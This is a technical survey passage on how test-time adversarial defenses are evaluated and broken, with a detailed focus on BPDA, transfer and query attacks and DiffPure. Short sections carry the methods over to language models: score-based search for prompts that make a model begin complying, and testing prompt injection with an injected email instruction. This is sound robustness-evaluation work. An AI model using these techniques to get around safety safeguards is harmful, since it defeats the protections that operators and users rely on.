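These checks are needed even when the attacker is assumed to have the weights. A threat model limits what an attacker knows and may change, so an attacker who has the weights can still ignore them and send queries. Developers sometimes omit the checks because their defense is meant for white-box attackers. After *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke one such defense, Sabre, by correcting a single line of code, Sabre's developers replied that gradient-free and label-only attacks were outside their threat model.

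Query attacks can also fail when a defense is randomized, because the same image can get different answers on successive queries. According to Carlini and colleagues, this was the most common reason for gradient-free attacks to fail.

### The anti-adversary defense

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, introduced the purifier, mentioned earlier, that raises the static model's confidence in its first guess, $\hat{y}$. It runs PGD in reverse:

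$$\gamma^{k+1} = \gamma^k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\gamma^k} L(f(x+\gamma^k), \hat{y})\big).$$

The classifier then receives $x+\gamma$. Each of the two steps has size $\alpha = 0.15$, almost five times the attacker's budget of 8/255.

Alfarra and colleagues tested the defense with AutoAttack, a standard suite introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). The suite combines Square, FAB, and two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that needs no tuning. It succeeds on an image if any of the four attacks fools the model. On their strongest static model, the defense raised robust accuracy from 60.5% to 79.2%. Under Square alone, robust accuracy rose from 66.2% to 80.7%, so the black-box result seemed to confirm the white-box one.

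But the defense can't correct a mistake. If the attacker has made the static model choose the wrong class, $\hat{y}$ is that class, and the defense pushes the image further into it. Apart from rare numerical effects, the defended system gives the same label as the static model on every input, so the decision boundary doesn't move. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged that anything that fools the static model also fools the defended one. They called an attacker who exploits this the least realistic case, because commercial services often reveal only a model's predictions.

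Croce and colleagues showed that an attacker with only those predictions does just as well. RayS with 10,000 queries reduced robust accuracy to 66.6%, the same as for the static model. When they computed APGD perturbations on the static model and transferred them, the robust accuracy of both systems fell to 63.7%.

The defense changes the scores by making the classifier extremely confident almost everywhere, which flattens the loss. If the correct class has a probability of 0.9999999999, for instance, single-precision arithmetic rounds it to 1, and the loss becomes 0. PGD then has little gradient to follow, and Square's queries no longer reveal which squares helped.

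Alfarra and colleagues had tried label-only attacks and measured 86.0% accuracy both with and without the defense. The static model's accuracy on clean images was about 88%, so those attacks had barely worked on either system. AutoAttack reduced the same static model's accuracy to 60.5%. Because the label-only attacks did so badly against a model with known weaknesses, their results can't show whether the defense works.

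### SODEF and the images that AutoAttack didn't change

*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more principled design, called SODEF. A network first turns the image into a list of features, $z(0)$. The features then change over time according to a learned differential equation, $dz/dt = f_\theta(z)$, and a final layer predicts the class from the result. Training encourages the features to start near a stable equilibrium, a point that draws nearby points toward it, so that small perturbations shrink. In the simplest case, $dz/dt = -(z - z^*)$, any offset from the equilibrium $z^*$ shrinks to 0.7% of its original size by time 5. But the theory covers only features that start close to the equilibrium, and a small change to the pixels may move them too far away.

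Kang and colleagues reported that adding SODEF to a TRADES model raised its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.7% to 57.8%. They had run AutoAttack on SODEF directly, and had also transferred its images from the TRADES model. Croce and colleagues repeated the transfer test on 1,000 images, then tried another way of making the images:

| System and attack | $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 |
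|---|---|---|
| TRADES model alone, AutoAttack | 53.9% | 59.1% |
| SODEF, transferred AutoAttack images | 60.9% | 66.8% |
| SODEF, transferred high-loss APGD images | 52.2% | 58.2% |

The difference came from a default in AutoAttack, which returns the original image when it fails to fool a model or when the model already misclassifies that image. This is harmless when AutoAttack runs directly on the model under test, because the count of failures stays the same, but it invalidates a transfer test. AutoAttack failed on 53.9% of the images, so SODEF received at least 539 of the 1,000 unperturbed. If the TRADES model also misclassified about 15% of clean images, as the one in Chen and Gu's tests did, the total was close to 700.

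The images that AutoAttack did change were also weak attacks, because AutoAttack doesn't try to make the model more confident in the wrong class after fooling it. A slightly different model may still classify those images correctly. Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD for 100 iterations with each of three loss functions and kept the high-loss images, even those that hadn't fooled the TRADES model. Against these images, SODEF did slightly worse than the model it was meant to protect.

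The same default had inflated the results for another 2021 purifier, by Mao and colleagues. They reported robust accuracy of 67.8% under transferred AutoAttack images but 64.6% under plain PGD, even though AutoAttack is built around improved versions of PGD and shouldn't be weaker. When Croce and colleagues reproduced the test, they got 67.0% with AutoAttack and 63.9% with APGD images that kept their perturbations.

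Even a correctly run transfer attack can greatly overestimate a defense's robustness. Uesato and colleagues tested a denoising network that had won a competition against more than 100 black-box attacks. It kept 75% accuracy under a transfer attack, but its gradients were usable, and PGD on the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to 0%.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues includes the same type of denoiser, and attack success against it varied widely with the transfer method. With a budget of 16/255, a basic iterative attack succeeded 5.9% of the time, while a newer method, GRA, succeeded 73.6% of the time. Against DiffPure, the success rates were 8.7% and 41.3%. A report that a defense "resists transfer attacks" therefore means little without the attack method and the source model.

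### Gradients and queries for language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a list of numbers. The gradient shows how to adjust those numbers slightly, but an attacker who can only change the text has to swap whole tokens. A swap changes the numbers so much that the gradient predicts its effect poorly, so the attacker must try many swaps and run the model on each. Reasoning adds another obstacle because the model generates its chain of thought one token at a time, and an ordinary gradient doesn't pass through the choice of each token.

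Gradient search can fail on a language model even when no defense has masked the gradients, so its failure is weaker evidence than a failed PGD attack on an image classifier. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning, random search and human attackers in addition to gradient search.

All three checks have rough counterparts for reasoning models. For transfer, the evaluator can reuse prompts that worked on other models, or on the same model with less reasoning. As with images, only their success is informative. For score-based search, the attacker changes a few tokens at random and keeps the change if the model becomes more likely to begin a compliant answer. This requires access to the model's token probabilities. Label-only search needs only a verdict, from a person or another model, on whether each answer gives the attacker what they wanted. It gets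 less information than RayS does, because a refusal doesn't show how close the prompt came to succeeding.

The unlimited-budget test also applies to prompt injection. The evaluator puts the attacker's instruction, such as one to send an email, in the user's own message, where the model should obey it. If the model still doesn't send the email, it may be unable to, so its resistance to the same instruction in a web page isn't evidence that the defense works.

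The anti-adversary case suggests a problem with score-based attacks on reasoning models. Such an attack might search for a prompt that makes the answer likely to open with agreement. If the model writes a long chain of thought first, the probability of that opening becomes hard to estimate from the prompt, and the search may stall even though the model would comply with just as many prompts as before. An evaluator who sees the attack success rate fall as reasoning gets longer should check whether the rate also drops for attacks that use only the final answer.

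## Getting a gradient through an iterative defense

Transfer and query attacks can reveal that a defense masks gradients, but a white-box attack usually finds more adversarial examples once it has a usable gradient through both the defense and the classifier. Many test-time defenses run a loop on each input, which makes that gradient hard to get.

Suppose a purifier applies a step $s$ to the image $N$ times, so that $x_0 = x$ and $x_{i+1} = s(x_i)$, and the classifier receives $x_N$. If $L$ is the classifier's loss, the chain rule gives

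$$\nabla_{x} L(x_N) = J_0^\top J_1^\top \cdots J_{N-1}^\top\, \nabla_{x_N} L(x_N).$$

The last factor is the classifier's ordinary gradient at the purified image, which is easy to compute. Each matrix $J_i$ describes how the output of one step of the loop responds to a small change in its input. These matrices cause the difficulty, which an attacker can deal with in four main ways.

### Four ways through the loop

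The most direct way to get a gradient is to backpropagate through every step of the defense, which gives the exact gradient. Developers sometimes skip this even when it is easy. One defense that Croce and colleagues retested takes a single gradient step to make the image look clean to a helper network. Its developers reported 65.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks transferred from several static models. When Croce and colleagues backpropagated through that step, the APGD attack reduced robust accuracy to 12.6%.

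A longer loop needs more memory because the software has to keep the intermediate results of every step for the backward pass. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven diffusion purifiers and marks nine of them as prone to running out of memory.

The gradient can also vanish. If each step shrinks a change to 0.7 of its size, 300 steps shrink it to about $10^{-46}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD can follow the sign of even a tiny gradient, but a gradient of zero gives it no direction to step in.

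Defense-GAN's developers probably had a similar problem when they attacked their own 2018 defense for MNIST. Defense-GAN uses gradient descent to search for the image closest to the input that a generative model can produce, then classifies that image instead. The developers backpropagated through the whole search, but their attack fooled the strongest model less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* concludes that unrolling the search had broken the gradient.

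An attacker can save time and memory by shortening the loop, which also leaves fewer matrices to multiply. The attacker computes perturbations against a version of the defense with, say, 5 steps instead of 20, then tests the perturbed images on the full defense. But the perturbations may exploit something in the short loop that the remaining steps would undo.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the full loop in the forward pass and replaces only its derivative, usually with the derivative of the identity function, which removes the matrices from the formula. The attacker runs the real purifier, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient to the original image.

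BPDA can treat the purifier's derivative as the identity, which is a reasonable approximation if the purifier's output stays close to its input. Croce and colleagues warn that this approach can become weaker when the loop has many iterations, and Wang and colleagues call it ineffective against diffusion purifiers. Several purifiers, however, take fixed-size steps in the direction of a gradient's sign. A small change to the image almost never flips a sign, so apart from clipping, the exact derivative of such a step is already the identity. Backpropagating through every step would then give the attacker no more information than BPDA does.

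The attacker can also use the intermediate iterates, which are the partly purified images $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Instead of taking the classifier's gradient only at the final image, the attack averages it over all of them:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_{x_i} L(x_i).$$

This pushes every stage of the purification toward a mistake. Each attack step requires $N$ classifier gradients, and the method still ignores how the original image influences the purifier's path.

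Sometimes an attacker can avoid the loop. *Obfuscated Gradients* describes an attack on Defense-GAN that searches only among images the generative model can produce, which a perfect purifier would return unchanged. The adversarial examples it found had an average distortion only 1.46 times that of adversarial examples for the undefended classifier. But Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and changed these images, so they failed against the actual defense. BPDA worked better and reduced accuracy to 55%.

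### BPDA on a rounding defense

Suppose a defense rounds its input to the nearest tenth, and the classifier outputs "positive" if the rounded value exceeds 0.55. The input is 0.60, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.12. After any small change, the input still rounds to 0.6, so the true gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move.

With BPDA, the attacker still rounds in the forward pass but pretends in the backward pass that rounding does nothing. The classifier's score is the rounded value minus 0.55. Its slope with respect to the rounded value is 1, so the attacker lowers the input, here in steps of 0.04:

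| Attack step | Input | After rounding | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.6 | Positive |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.6 | Positive |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.5 | Negative |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.5 | Negative |

The attack uses its whole budget to reach 0.48, but a budget slightly above 0.05 would have been enough. An evaluator who relied on the true gradient would have counted this input as safe at 0.12.

A poor stand-in can make BPDA fail on an equally weak defense. Suppose the defense rounds the input to one decimal place and subtracts the result from 1, and the classifier answers "positive" if the output exceeds 0.35. The input 0.60 becomes 0.4, which is positive. With the identity as the stand-in, the attacker again lowers the input, but at 0.48 the defense outputs 0.5 and the answer is still positive. A better stand-in is $1 - x$, whose slope of −1 leads the attacker to raise the input instead. At 0.72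 the defense outputs 0.3, and the answer flips. When a BPDA attack fails, the evaluator should try other stand-ins before concluding that the defense works.

The stand-in belongs only in the backward pass. If the identity replaced the defense in both passes, the attacker would be targeting the undefended classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients* reports that using the stand-in in both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, the purifier based on a generative model. BPDA also tends to need more iterations than an ordinary gradient attack, because each step is only approximately right.

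### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Of nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, seven relied on masked gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients* introduced BPDA and used it, along with other techniques, to attack those seven. Six failed completely, and Defense-GAN held up in part. Several of the defenses are randomized, which calls for expectation over transformation (EOT), an attack that averages the gradient over many runs.

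| Defense | What masks the gradient | Successful attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each color value with a row of zeros and ones | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Non-differentiable operations, some of them random | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detection method | Search for nearest neighbors | High-confidence adversarial examples | 5% |
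| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off units | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomly changes the image's size and position | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Long purification loop | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Long search loop | BPDA | 55% |

The figures come from different datasets and budgets, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. The two defenses that didn't mask their gradients both used adversarial training, and their developers' claims held up.

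Masked gradients can spoil training as well as testing, as happened with thermometer encoding. Its developers designed an attack for the encoded images, used it for adversarial training, and reported 80% robust accuracy. Adversarial images transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%. This black-box attack beat the white-box one, which was already a sign that the white-box attack was weak. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%. Ordinary adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so the network that had learned to resist the weak attack was less robust.

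The PixelDefend paper dismissed an attack on the whole system because it would take too much computation and the gradients would vanish. It reported 46% robust accuracy for an ordinarily trained classifier defended by PixelDefend. BPDA avoided both obstacles and reduced that accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier didn't make it more robust.

Developers responded to such results by testing more carefully. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But most of the thirteen defenses they broke added no robustness. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other team didn't reply.

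One of the thirteen defenses masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the $k$ largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image changes which outputs survive, so the predictions change abruptly and the gradient is of little use. Tramèr and colleagues found that when a loss is this hard to differentiate, a query attack can sometimes optimize it better than a white-box attack.

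None of the thirteen attacks needed a new technique, and all were simpler than the attacks the developers had tried. The difficulty was working out which part of a defense to target and which loss to use. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

### Nine test-time defenses retested

Croce and colleagues faced the same problem with defenses that optimize at test time. The table gives each defense's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and how long it takes to classify an image relative to the static model. The $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it is 2/255.

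| Defense | Reported | Re-measured | Static model | Cost | Attack used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× | Transferred APGD |
| Closed-loop control | 50% (34.5% when reproduced) | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× | APGD with BPDA |
| Hedge defense | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× | Transferred APGD with BPDA and EOT |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× | RayS |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× | APGD with intermediate iterates |
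| Inference with manifold transformation | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× | APGD |
| AID-purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× | APGD with BPDA |
| Contrastive reversal | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× | APGD with BPDA and EOT |
| Score-based purification | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× | APGD with EOT |

Five of the static models were already robust, and none became more robust with its defense. Four became less robust. SODEF, hedge defense and contrastive reversal lost only one or two points, so it is safer to conclude that they added nothing. AID-purifier's loss of 5.5 points is clearer evidence of harm. The other four defenses improved on their static models, but those models started with little or no robustness, and none of the four defenses was as robust as an ordinary adversarially trained network.

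Closed-loop control assumes that a perturbation distorts the image's representation more and more as it passes through the network. At each layer, the defense adds an offset to the activations to bring them closer to a pattern learned from ordinary data. It finds all the offsets by gradient descent, then makes a final pass to get the prediction. Its developers argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to push every offset toward zero and because differentiating through the optimization was too difficult.

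Croce and colleagues rejected both arguments because a defense can fail even when its offsets aren't zero, and an attacker can approximate the gradient. They let the defense compute its offsets, treated these as constants, and differentiated only the final pass. With this gradient, the same 20-step PGD attack reduced robust accuracy to 9.5%, compared with 34.5% before, and APGD reduced it to 5.6%.

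An attacker could try something similar on a reasoning model by letting it write its chain of thought, holding that text fixed, and computing a gradient for the final answer alone. The model would write a new chain of thought after each change to the prompt. But the approximation could be much worse than in closed-loop control, because a small change to the prompt may produce a completely different chain of thought.

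Self-supervised purification compares the classifier's outputs on two altered versions of the same image, then changes the image to reduce any disagreement between them. It takes five PGD steps at each of eleven purification budgets and keeps the result with the lowest disagreement, for a total of 110 forward and backward passes. In the developers' tests, a one-step attack often did better than PGD, which suggests masked gradients. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over the intermediate iterates and ran APGD for 1,000 iterations. Robust accuracy fell from 51.0% to 3.7%.

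Hedge defense changes the image to increase the classifier's loss on all classes at once. Its developers argued that wrong predictions are less stable than correct ones, so this should undo mistakes without changing most correct predictions. To attack the defense, Croce and colleagues shortened its loop from 20 steps to 5, used BPDA, and averaged over four random starts. They then tested the resulting images on the full defense.

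They did this with three static models. With perturbations computed on the static models alone, the defense appeared to add three, six and nine points of robust accuracy. When they counted an image as broken if either those perturbations or the attack through the shortened loop worked, the defended models had robust accuracies of 61.0%, 59.2% and 45.2%, compared with 63.0%, 59.2% and 45.0% without the defense. The shortened loop was close enough to the full one for the attack to remove the apparent gain.

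AID-purifier had helped only on SVHN. When Croce and colleagues ran APGD on that dataset for 1,000 iterations with ten restarts, the defense's robust accuracy fell further, from 29.1% to 25.0%. An even longer attack may reduce the remaining gain.

Contrastive reversal takes 40 steps to make altered versions of an image look alike to a helper network and different from other images. Those other images come from the same batch, so an attacker who controls the batch can influence them too. With BPDA and 16 runs per gradient, Croce and colleagues measured 58.4%, one point below the static model. They could only run batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have hurt the defense. However, its results under transfer attacks matched the published ones. When they kept the comparison images separate and hidden from the attacker, the defense didn't improve on the static model even under transfer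 attacks.

### What Croce and colleagues recommend

The most effective attack varied from defense to defense, and Croce and colleagues couldn't offer a standard test for all of them. They advise evaluators to start with transfer and query attacks, then run APGD on the full defense with several losses and restarts. If the gradient fails, they recommend adding BPDA and trying more than one stand-in, including the intermediate iterates. For a random defense, evaluators should use EOT or fix the random seed. The last step is an attack designed for the specific defense.

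They also ask developers to weigh any gain in robustness against the extra computation. Contrastive reversal, for instance, made classification about 400 times slower without improving robustness.

Despite these results, Croce and colleagues consider test-time defenses promising. They refuted nine defenses, which doesn't rule out a better one. They also suggest that a defense's extra computation could become an advantage if it forces the attacker to do even more computation.

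### Defenses for CLIP in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on test-time defenses concerns CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To classify an image, CLIP turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding and compares this with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". It needs no training on the particular classes. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training, the obvious protection, scales poorly with model size and doesn't carry over to other threat models. This makes defenses that leave CLIP's weights unchanged attractive.

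*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) proposed test-time counterattacks (TTC). It found that adversarial images are "falsely stable", meaning that a little random noise moves their embeddings less than it moves those of clean images. When TTC detects this, it takes a few PGD steps to push the image's embedding as far as possible from its original position. Across 16 datasets with an attack budget of 1/255, TTC raised CLIP's average robust accuracy from 2.7% to 39.2%.

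In these tests, the attacker had CLIP's weights but didn't know about the counterattack. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can circumvent test-time defenses. Their appendix outlines such an attack, which shortens the counterattack to a single step and differentiates through it, but gives no results.

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) presents a defense that flips and rotates the image in five ways and measures how each change shifts the embedding. If the shifts point in similar directions, the defense treats the image as adversarial and corrects the embedding along the average shift. Under a 10-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, ATAC had an average robust accuracy of 80.9% across 13 datasets, while undefended CLIP got 62.6% of the clean images right.

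True robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy on clean images, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Yet on one dataset, ATAC classified 16.5% of clean images correctly and 65.6% of attacked ones. Su and Balogh noticed this problem and attributed it to PGD, which pushes the embedding directly away from the correct class. The direction of the push therefore reveals that class, and ATAC can reverse the push.

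Their experiments on six datasets support this explanation. When the attack targeted a particular wrong class instead, ATAC's average accuracy fell from 81.4% to 35.4%. It rose to 88.7% when they raised the budget to half the range of color values. A budget that large is enough to turn any image plain gray, so the attack was clearly failing.

Su and Balogh then attacked both defenses adaptively. Their best attack on ATAC maximizes the loss of the whole system while aligning the shifts so that the correction switches on. On a different selection of six datasets, average robust accuracy fell from 76.7% to 7.2% for ATAC and from 16.5% to 1.3% for TTC. They describe ATAC's remaining robustness as nontrivial. It is higher than that of undefended CLIP, but a stronger attack could reduce it further.

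Later papers have also found TTC weak, though some use stronger versions of ordinary attacks to show it. Kim and Um (2026) report in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* that TTC's accuracy on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, fell from 78.8% under a weak one-step attack to 26.3% under 100-step PGD with four times the budget. Their own defense, which applies counterattacks to several altered copies of the image and adjusts the strength for each copy, scored 80.6% under the stronger attack. More steps and a larger budget make PGD stronger, but ATAC's results show that a high score under PGD can be poor evidence that a defense of this kind is robust.

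The same caution applies to *FPT-Noise* (2025), which reports raising CLIP's average robust accuracy from 0.07% to 56.9% under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues point out that AutoAttack was not designed for defenses that optimize at test time. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) adjusts its correction to each image and reports gains against many attack types and budgets. Testing against varied attacks helps, but it can't replace an attack designed for that specific correction rule. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) acknowledges that existing test-time defenses remain vulnerable to attacks designed around them.

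Some older defenses are still used as baselines. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 40.5% for hedge defense and 78.5% for the anti-adversary defense, compared with 1.1% for CLIP alone. Croce and colleagues had earlier found no real gain from either defense on ordinary classifiers. A new defense that beats these baselines under the same attack may only be better at disrupting that attack.

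Outside the work on CLIP, *DIGN* (2026) tests a defense that adds noise to the image and then filters it. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 75.8% under a BPDA attack that replaced the filter with the identity function on the backward pass, and 75.7% under Square, a query attack. The paper counts this agreement as support for the defense, but a white-box attack doing no better than a query attack could also mean that the white-box attack was weak. The BPDA attack used only 20 steps and switched off the noise while computing the perturbation. A longer attack that averages over the noise and tries other replacements for the filter would help settle the question.

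*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents SAFER, a defense that combines predictions from randomly altered copies of an image while the model adapts to incoming data. SAFER does well against transferred perturbations, but it loses most of its advantage over the same model without SAFER when the attacker averages gradients over eight of these copies at each step. The paper therefore limits its claim to black-box transfer attacks and leaves robustness to a fully adaptive attacker as an open problem.

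## How the measured robustness of diffusion purification fell

DiffPure, the diffusion purifier that Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines a long loop with randomness. Its measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, fell from about 71% to about 46% within two years because researchers found better ways to attack the same defense.

### How DiffPure works

DiffPure treats an incoming image $x_a$, which may contain a perturbation, in three steps:

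1. Mix the image with random noise $z$, in an amount set by the diffusion time $t^*$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,z .$$

2. Run the diffusion model from time $t^*$ back to time 0 to remove the noise.
3. Classify the result.

$\alpha$ falls from 1 at time 0, when the image is unchanged, to nearly 0 at time 1, when almost only noise is left. The usual setting for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is $t^* = 0.1$. With the standard noise schedule, this multiplies the image by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, on the −1 to 1 scale these diffusion models use for color values. The attacker can change a value by only about 0.06 on that scale.

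The denoising follows a differential equation, which the software solves in small steps:

$$d\hat{x} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[\hat{x} + 2 s_\theta(\hat{x}, t)\big]\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w} .$$

Time runs backward here, so $dt$ is negative. $\beta(t)$ is the noise schedule, and the last term adds a little new random noise. The neural network $s_\theta$ estimates the direction that makes the image more typical of noisy training images. With steps of 0.001, DiffPure runs this network 100 times per image.

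Nie and colleagues justify the method with two theorems. The first shows that as the same amount of noise is added to clean and attacked images, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, never increases. With enough noise, the two become hard to tell apart, so a denoiser trained only on clean images should handle both.

Too much noise also destroys what the picture shows. The second theorem expresses this trade-off by bounding the distance between the purified image and the original clean image $x$. With high probability,

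$$\|\hat{x}(0) - x\| \leq \|\delta\| + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1} + C_2\,\gamma(t^*) ,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $\gamma(t^*)$ grows with the amount of noise. The last two terms are a reason to keep $t^*$ small.

Neither theorem shows that DiffPure removes the perturbation. The first shows that noise brings the distributions closer, but they may still be far apart at $t^* = 0.1$. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBM* that the second theorem's bound can never fall below $\|\delta\|$, the size of the perturbation.

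The noise can be five times as large as the perturbation in every color value and still not hide it, because the noise mostly cancels out across the image while the perturbation adds up. Suppose every weight has size $m$ in the linear score that Goodfellow and colleagues used as an illustration. After DiffPure's first step, the perturbation still shifts a CIFAR-10 image's score by about $182m$, while the noise typically shifts it by about $18m$.

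### Five ways to compute the gradient

Backpropagating through 100 runs of a large network takes more memory than a graphics card usually has. Developers of earlier purifiers had avoided the problem by using black-box attacks or approximate gradients such as BPDA. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation that retraces the image's path through the purifier and updates the gradient along the way. It stores no intermediate results, so its memory use stays constant however many times the network runs.

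Under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, the measured robust accuracy was 70.6% for one classifier and 71.3% for another. The largest gain over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 was 5.4 points. But the adjoint gradient is accurate only if the numerical solver closely retraces the purification path.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, such as 10 instead of 100. The attacker backpropagates directly through this shorter version, then tests the perturbed image on the full defense.

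*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) backpropagated through the full purification process. The attack runs the purifier once and saves only the intermediate images. Then, working backward from the last step, it reruns one step at a time, computes the gradient through that step, and frees the memory. This is a form of gradient checkpointing, which uses less memory but more computation.

DiffAttack also adds a loss that pushes each partly denoised image away from the image that had the same noise level while noise was being added. This gives the attack useful gradients from intermediate denoising steps, even if the classifier's gradient fades as it propagates back through them.

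Li and colleagues combined checkpointing with ordinary PGD and EOT. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) then corrected errors in earlier checkpointing code.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It includes GDMP, a 2022 purifier that pulls the image toward the original input during denoising so that the content survives more noise.

| Evaluation | Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Steps | Samples per step | DiffPure | GDMP |
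|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint method | – | – | 70.6–71.3% | – |
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | Identity function | – | – | 81.5% | 75.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 200 | 20 | 74.4% | – |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Surrogate process | – | – | 63.6% | – |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Surrogate process | 200 | 20 | 46.8% | 24.1% |
| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack | Exact, one segment at a time | – | – | 45.3–46.9% | – |
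| Li and colleagues | PGD with EOT | Exact, with checkpointing | 200 | 20 | 45.8% | 22.1% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack | Exact, with corrections | 10 | up to 128 | 48.1% | 19.5% |

The classifiers and test images differ between rows, and several results were measured on only 256 or 512 images, so differences of two or three points mean little.

### Why the early attacks were weak

In Lee and Kim's results, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 46.8% only when both the attack and the gradient method changed, to PGD and the surrogate process. It was 74.4% under PGD with adjoint gradients and 63.6% under AutoAttack with the surrogate process.

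AutoAttack is usually stronger than PGD on static models, but it can do worse than PGD against diffusion purification. Kang and colleagues' account of randomized purifiers suggests why. The same image may be classified correctly after one purification and wrongly after the next, so a single mistake doesn't show that a perturbation works reliably. An attack that stops optimizing an image after the first mistake may keep a perturbation that usually fails. DiffAttack continues to optimize images that the system already misclassifies.

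BPDA had broken PixelDefend in 2018, but it was the weakest of the attacks that Lee and Kim tried on DiffPure. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that BPDA relies on the purifier bringing adversarial examples close to clean data. But DiffPure covers fine detail with noise and then generates new detail. A small change to the input needn't reappear in the output, so the derivative of the identity function, which BPDA uses, is a poor approximation of the purifier's derivative. An evaluator who relied on BPDA alone would have overestimated DiffPure's robust accuracy by at least 35 percentage points.

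Query attacks wouldn't have exposed the problem either. In Kang and colleagues' tests, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 82.8% under Square and 83.4% under SPSA, compared with 70.6% under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. The white-box attack was stronger than the query attacks, as expected, but it still overstated robust accuracy by more than 20 points.

The adjoint method had also made SODEF, the defense based on a learned differential equation, look more robust than it was. When Lee and Kim backpropagated directly, its measured robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 49.3%, below the static model's 53.7%.

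DiffPure's measured robust accuracy with a single purification now seems fairly stable. It was 46.2% when Li and colleagues doubled the number of steps and 45.6% when they doubled the number of samples. DiffAttack and the surrogate process gave similar results with different gradients. A new kind of attack could lower the figure, but more effort with the same attack probably won't lower it much.

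Such an evaluation takes a lot of compute. With 200 attack steps, 20 samples per step and 100 network runs per purification, the attacker runs the denoising network 400,000 times for each image, not counting the backward passes.

### Errors in the exact gradient

Software that backpropagates through every step can still return a wrong gradient. Kassis and colleagues found several ways this had happened with diffusion purifiers.

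One was a rounding error. Checkpointing has to repeat each denoising step exactly during the backward pass, but a widely used solver stores the time in a different number format from ordinary program code. Code that doesn't account for this repeats the steps at slightly different times, and the errors accumulate over the loop.

Guided purifiers such as GDMP compare the image with the original input at every step, so the input affects the result through each comparison as well as through the starting point. The guidance is often a gradient, and standard software doesn't differentiate through a gradient by default, so earlier attacks missed part of the input's influence. If the guidance is random, the backward pass must also reuse the random values from the forward pass.

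A third error was in the code for Wang, Fu and colleagues' *DiffHammer* (2024), an attack that concentrates on the purification paths most likely to fail. According to Kassis and colleagues, the code ran the purifier with small steps but computed gradients as if the steps had been larger. Many earlier evaluations also averaged too few purifications per gradient, which made the gradients noisy.

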